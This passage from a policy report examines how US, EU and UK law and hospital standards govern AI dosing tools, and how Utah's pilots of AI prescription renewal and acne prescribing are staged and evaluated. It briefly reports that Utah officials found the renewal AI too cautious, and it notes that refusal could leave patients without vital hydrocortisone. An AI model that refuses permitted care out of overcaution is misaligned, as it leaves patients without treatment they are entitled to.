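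The duty to check comes partly from prescribing law. In the United States, a pharmacy can dispense a prescription drug only on the order of someone state law allows to prescribe, though Utah has made exceptions for the AI pilots described in the next section. For opioids and other controlled drugs, a federal regulation makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and gives the pharmacist who fills the order a "corresponding responsibility". Federal law also requires states to have pharmacists screen Medicaid patients' prescriptions for problems, including incorrect doses and durations, before dispensing. Many states apply similar rules to all patients. These duties still apply when software suggests the dose.

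Professional standards also apply. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, holds them responsible for every prescription they sign. In 2024, the US Federation of State Medical Boards advised that physicians who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. A doctor who ignores these standards can face discipline even if the patient comes to no harm.

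Liability usually matters only after an injury, when a court generally asks whether a reasonably careful clinician would have acted in the same way. Suppose a tool recommends 30 mg of hydrocortisone for a feverish patient and cites its source correctly. The doctor tells the patient to take that dose without asking about vomiting, and the patient collapses. The correct citation would be a weak defence if most doctors would have asked. A doctor who skips a check that hospital policy requires may also find it harder to defend the decision in court.

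In October 2026, health care provider groups were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The groups argue that these companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. That is true of errors that appear when software is tested on thousands of cases, such as the program that mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone, but less so when the software lacks a fact about one patient that only the clinician or the patient can supply.

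### US rules for electronic record systems

Many doctors will see dosing advice inside an electronic health record. The US health department certifies these record systems, and a rule it adopted in 2024 covers their decision support. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to let users see information about the software behind a recommendation. For predictive tools, meaning those that learned from data, the rule lists 31 items, including the intended use, known risks, training data and results of outside testing. Developers must also manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply.

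A doctor with this information could see, for example, that a vancomycin model had never been tested on children. But the rule does not require the doctor to read it, and it does not cover a chatbot open in another window. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a broader cut to its certification rules. Without them, doctors would depend more on what makers disclose voluntarily or to satisfy the FDA's criteria.

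### European device and AI rules

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is Class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. For all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body, before it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it.

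All four steroid tools would therefore probably be medical devices in the EU, including the well-explained one for endocrinologists. A literal reading of the rule would put the emergency tool in Class III, since a wrong dose can kill. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software drives the decision, so it might be lower.

Language models can be certified as medical devices through this process. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the first was Prof Valmed, which uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published research and was certified in Class IIb in 2025. The general versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no CE mark as medical devices, according to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*.

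A hospital that writes its own dosing software can avoid certification only if it has a suitable quality system, keeps the software within its own organisation, and justifies why no product on the market meets its patients' needs. *The AMPEL Platform* (2026) proposes that hospitals develop such software together as open source.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring verification by mandating human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, a category that covers most dosing software. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary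 competence, training and authority.

Even these articles do not require a doctor to recalculate a dose. The Act's only requirement that two people verify an AI system's result before anyone acts on it applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by face recognition, and not to medicines.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would simplify the device rules and move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws, where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. If lawmakers accept that change, makers of dosing software may never have to comply with Article 14 in its present form.

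Liability rules will change sooner in the EU, where countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that explicitly treats software as a product. A patient injured by dosing software that went on sale after that date will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

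### British device rules and NHS safety standards

Great Britain regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. Under the British rules, much decision-support software falls into Class I, the lowest risk class. Its maker can declare that it complies, without an independent assessment, and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The agency plans to move more software into higher classes. Until it does, a dosing tool that needs a certificate in the EU may need only a self-declaration in Great Britain.

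NHS England treats two further standards as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that introduce and use them. Under both standards, the maker or organisation must appoint a registered clinician with suitable training as its clinical safety officer, keep a log of ways the system could hurt patients, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

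The maker of a sick-day steroid tool could log the hazard that the software calculates an emergency dose from a recently reduced daily dose. It might reduce the risk by requiring the user to answer a question about dose changes. A hospital or GP practice would then look for hazards in its own setting. If its records leave out medicines prescribed elsewhere, it might require staff to confirm the medicine list with the patient.

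This is the most practical approach described so far, because it makes somebody think about how the software will fail in a particular clinic. But the quality of a hazard log depends on the people who write it. Neither standard specifies how a doctor should check an individual dose, unless the hospital makes such a check one of its own safety measures.

### What American hospital organisations ask for

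The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and many rely on its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. Its medication standards call for a pharmacist to review orders, including the dose, route and frequency, before the drug is dispensed, except in emergencies or when a doctor controls the ordering, preparation and administration. The vomiting patient may therefore get the injection before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. This strengthens the argument for regulating the software, because a hurried doctor may be the only person who checks its advice.

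In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published voluntary guidance on AI. They advise hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI tools, train staff, monitor the tools after introducing them and report safety problems confidentially.

ASHP, the professional association for pharmacists in American hospitals and health systems, likewise recommends that a pharmacist review orders before the first dose except in emergencies. It also wants pharmacists to help choose, validate and monitor AI that affects medicines.

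The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit organisation, recommends independent double checks only for selected high-risk drugs and situations, because staff who must double-check everything tend to do it badly. It publishes a list of high-alert medicines, those most likely to cause serious harm when someone makes a mistake. The hospital list includes insulin, opioids and anticoagulants. It does not include hydrocortisone, so a hospital that double-checks only the drugs on the list would not double-check a stress dose of it.

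### The rules compared

| Source | Whom it binds or advises | Verification it requires | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) | Software makers | A professional must be able to review the basis; nobody has to do so | Yes |
| FDA guidance, January 2026 | Software makers | Recommends what to disclose for that review | No |
| US rule on certified record systems | Developers of those systems | Users must be able to see information about the tool | Yes, for certification; repeal proposed |
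| US prescribing and pharmacy law | Prescribers and pharmacists | A prescriber authorises the drug; a pharmacist screens the dose in many cases | Yes |
| Negligence law | Clinicians and hospitals | The care a reasonable professional would take | Yes, usually enforced after harm |
| Joint Commission medication standards | Accredited US hospitals | A pharmacist reviews orders before dispensing, with exceptions | For accreditation |
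| ASHP and ISMP recommendations | US hospitals and pharmacists | Pharmacist review; independent double checks for selected drugs | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Rule 11 | Software makers | A notified body assesses most dosing software; no check of each dose | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI | A competent person must be able to oversee and override the system | Not yet for medical devices |
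| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Software makers in Great Britain | The maker shows that the product complies, often by self-declaration | Yes |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Makers, and health organisations in England | A clinical safety officer oversees the assessment of hazards | Yes |
| General Medical Council standards | UK doctors | The doctor takes responsibility for each prescription signed | Yes, through professional discipline |

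## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing without a clinician's approval of each order

Since October 2025, Utah has signed agreements that let software from a few companies authorise some prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional may do. A physician approves every order at first, then checks orders after the software has sent them, and finally checks only a sample.

### What the companies are exempt from

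Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency in charge of that rule also signs the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

The first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, a New York start-up with a health chatbot. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) is the final text despite its title, and was signed in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI renew a Utah resident's existing prescription and send it to a pharmacist. The division agrees not to treat this as unlicensed practice and waives parts of the state's telehealth rules.

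Every renewal carries a physician's name. The division agrees not to discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient. This protection, which would cover a physician who never looked at the case, is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". The physician could still face a malpractice claim.

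The agreement does not waive federal law, privacy law or a patient's right to sue. The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to set aside their own money for claims.

### Repeating a dose

The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for common chronic conditions. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in a headache remedy. The pilot excludes controlled drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) adds that it excludes injectables, ADHD drugs and painkillers. "Painkillers" must mean opioids here, because ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list. The list also includes apixaban and hydrocortisone, but not insulin, warfarin, lithium, digoxin or phenytoin.

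The AI can only repeat a prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days. A new drug, a different dose or a different frequency has to come from a physician. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the label or bottle.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a US prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
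4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The AI system must refer the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, if the information conflicts, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician.

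The Surescripts check is a sensible safeguard. If the man whose hydrocortisone dose fell after he started crinecerfont uploaded a photo of an old bottle, the software should find the newer prescription and send his case to a physician.

Even so, a dose can become wrong while the prescription stays the same. Suppose a woman who weighs 58 kg takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation. Her weight already meets one of the two criteria needed to halve the dose, and she meets the second when she turns 80. The agreement does not list weight among the topics the AI must cover, though its guidelines may prompt it to ask.

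Adrenal insufficiency is one of the two uses listed for hydrocortisone, so a woman with Addison's disease could renew her hydrocortisone through the pilot. She would still need a clinician to renew her fludrocortisone, which is not on the list, or her emergency injection, and to change her sick-day plan. Running out of hydrocortisone could kill her within days, so being able to renew it late on a Sunday night may matter more to her than to almost any other patient.

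### Results so far

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

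A clinician was still approving every renewal at that point, so these results provide little evidence about what happens without approval. The report also does not give the number of renewals, which is needed to estimate an error rate. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials add that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that the AI tended to be too cautious. Too much caution can be harmful, since refusing to renew hydrocortisone could leave a patient without it.

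Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision from the office.

### The acne pilot

The second kind of pilot lets an AI start a treatment. Utah has approved a one-year pilot of a Nolla Health service that prescribes acne treatments to adults based on photos of the face and answers to set questions. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The service costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

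The software chooses from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample, though accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews. The state's FAQ calls for two physicians to approve each early prescription, followed by weekly reviews and then a monthly check of at least 10%. To move to the second stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of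 the time and never miss a reason to exclude a patient.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Automation bias could have raised that figure if the clinicians saw the AI's choice before making their own.

### What a run of safe cases can show

If a share p of an AI's prescriptions contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n prescriptions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n prescriptions without a serious error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The last column of the table shows how likely an AI that makes a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions would be to pass each stage.

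| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages, as first agreed) | 0.24% | 29% |

Passing the first 250 cases is weak evidence that a service won't make rare but serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 put someone in hospital, the service would probably still get through those cases without a problem, but at 100,000 renewals a year it would put about 100 people in hospital. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

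The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, roughly as the pharmacists did in the previous tests, the limits double to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Checking only a sample finds errors even more slowly. An error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would turn up in a 10% sample about once in every 10,000 prescriptions.

A high rate of agreement with clinicians does not rule out dangerous errors. In a separate Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows up to four disagreements, all of which could be dangerous.

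It also matters which patients make up the 250. Doctronic's AI could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each medication group, as well as the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, a physician would have to approve 2,250 renewals instead of 250. This is an improvement, but the list puts hydrocortisone in the same class as ibuprofen and hay fever tablets, so that group could reach 250 without including anyone with adrenal insufficiency.

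The same uncertainty is easier to accept for low-risk drugs. If 3% of Nolla's patients got the wrong cream, most of them would have sore skin or acne that did not clear, and they could stop using the cream. Pregnancy is the main exception, and the software probably has to rely on the patient to report it. By contrast, a wrong apixaban dose can cause a stroke or a serious bleed, and a review a week later may be too late.

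The office says it is less willing to test an AI when its mistakes would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, a physician should keep approving renewals of apixaban and hydrocortisone for much longer than those of hay fever tablets. Removing flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, also fits that standard, although the state did so only after approving the drug list.

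### The case for the pilots

Supporters mainly argue that patients can't get renewals easily enough. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. An AI renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians costs $39. Clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the AI may ask more questions than a busy doctor would.

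In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100 billion. These figures overstate what faster renewals could achieve because they include people who forget their tablets, cannot afford them or stop over side effects. Faster renewals help only people whose prescriptions have run out.

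In its status report, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard from people who liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. To measure the main benefit, the state would need to compare how often patients run out of medicine with and without the service.

### Objections from doctors, and the replies

In a letter to the office on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the fact. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The American Medical Association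 has also raised concerns.

The pilot continued, but the state arranged for outsiders to validate Doctronic's data, and a working group from the board now reviews new proposals. The board was right to complain about being left out. The later changes to the drug list and the pilot's stages suggest that earlier review by clinicians would have helped.

Some critics object that there was too little evidence before launch. Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. TechRepublic describes an analysis in JAMA Health Forum that found meaningful safeguards but limited pre-launch evidence. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether to renew a blood-pressure prescription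 for another 90 days.

The first stage can serve as a test, since a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The test can reveal common mistakes, but 250 cases are too few to reveal rare ones.

Another concern is that the AI may not see the patient's full medical record. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the record for the pilot, and compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The comparison is reasonable, but a doctor who has treated someone for years may remember a fall or a failing kidney that the patient doesn't think to mention. The state's slides for the board list better requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

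Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI is liable for mistakes as a signing doctor would be. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. The policy may help pay an injured patient, but the patient would still have to establish who was at fault.

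### Federal law and the bills in Congress

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions about whether the software is a medical device and whether it needed FDA review before launch. Software that prescribes without a professional's review would not qualify for the decision-support exemption described in the previous section.

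Two federal bills could change this. One, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs if state law authorised them to, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. It is unclear whether Utah's temporary agreements would count as authorisation, since they are mostly promises not to enforce existing rules.

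The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, is broader. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, as Hooper Lundy explains. Neither bill appears to have passed Congress, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
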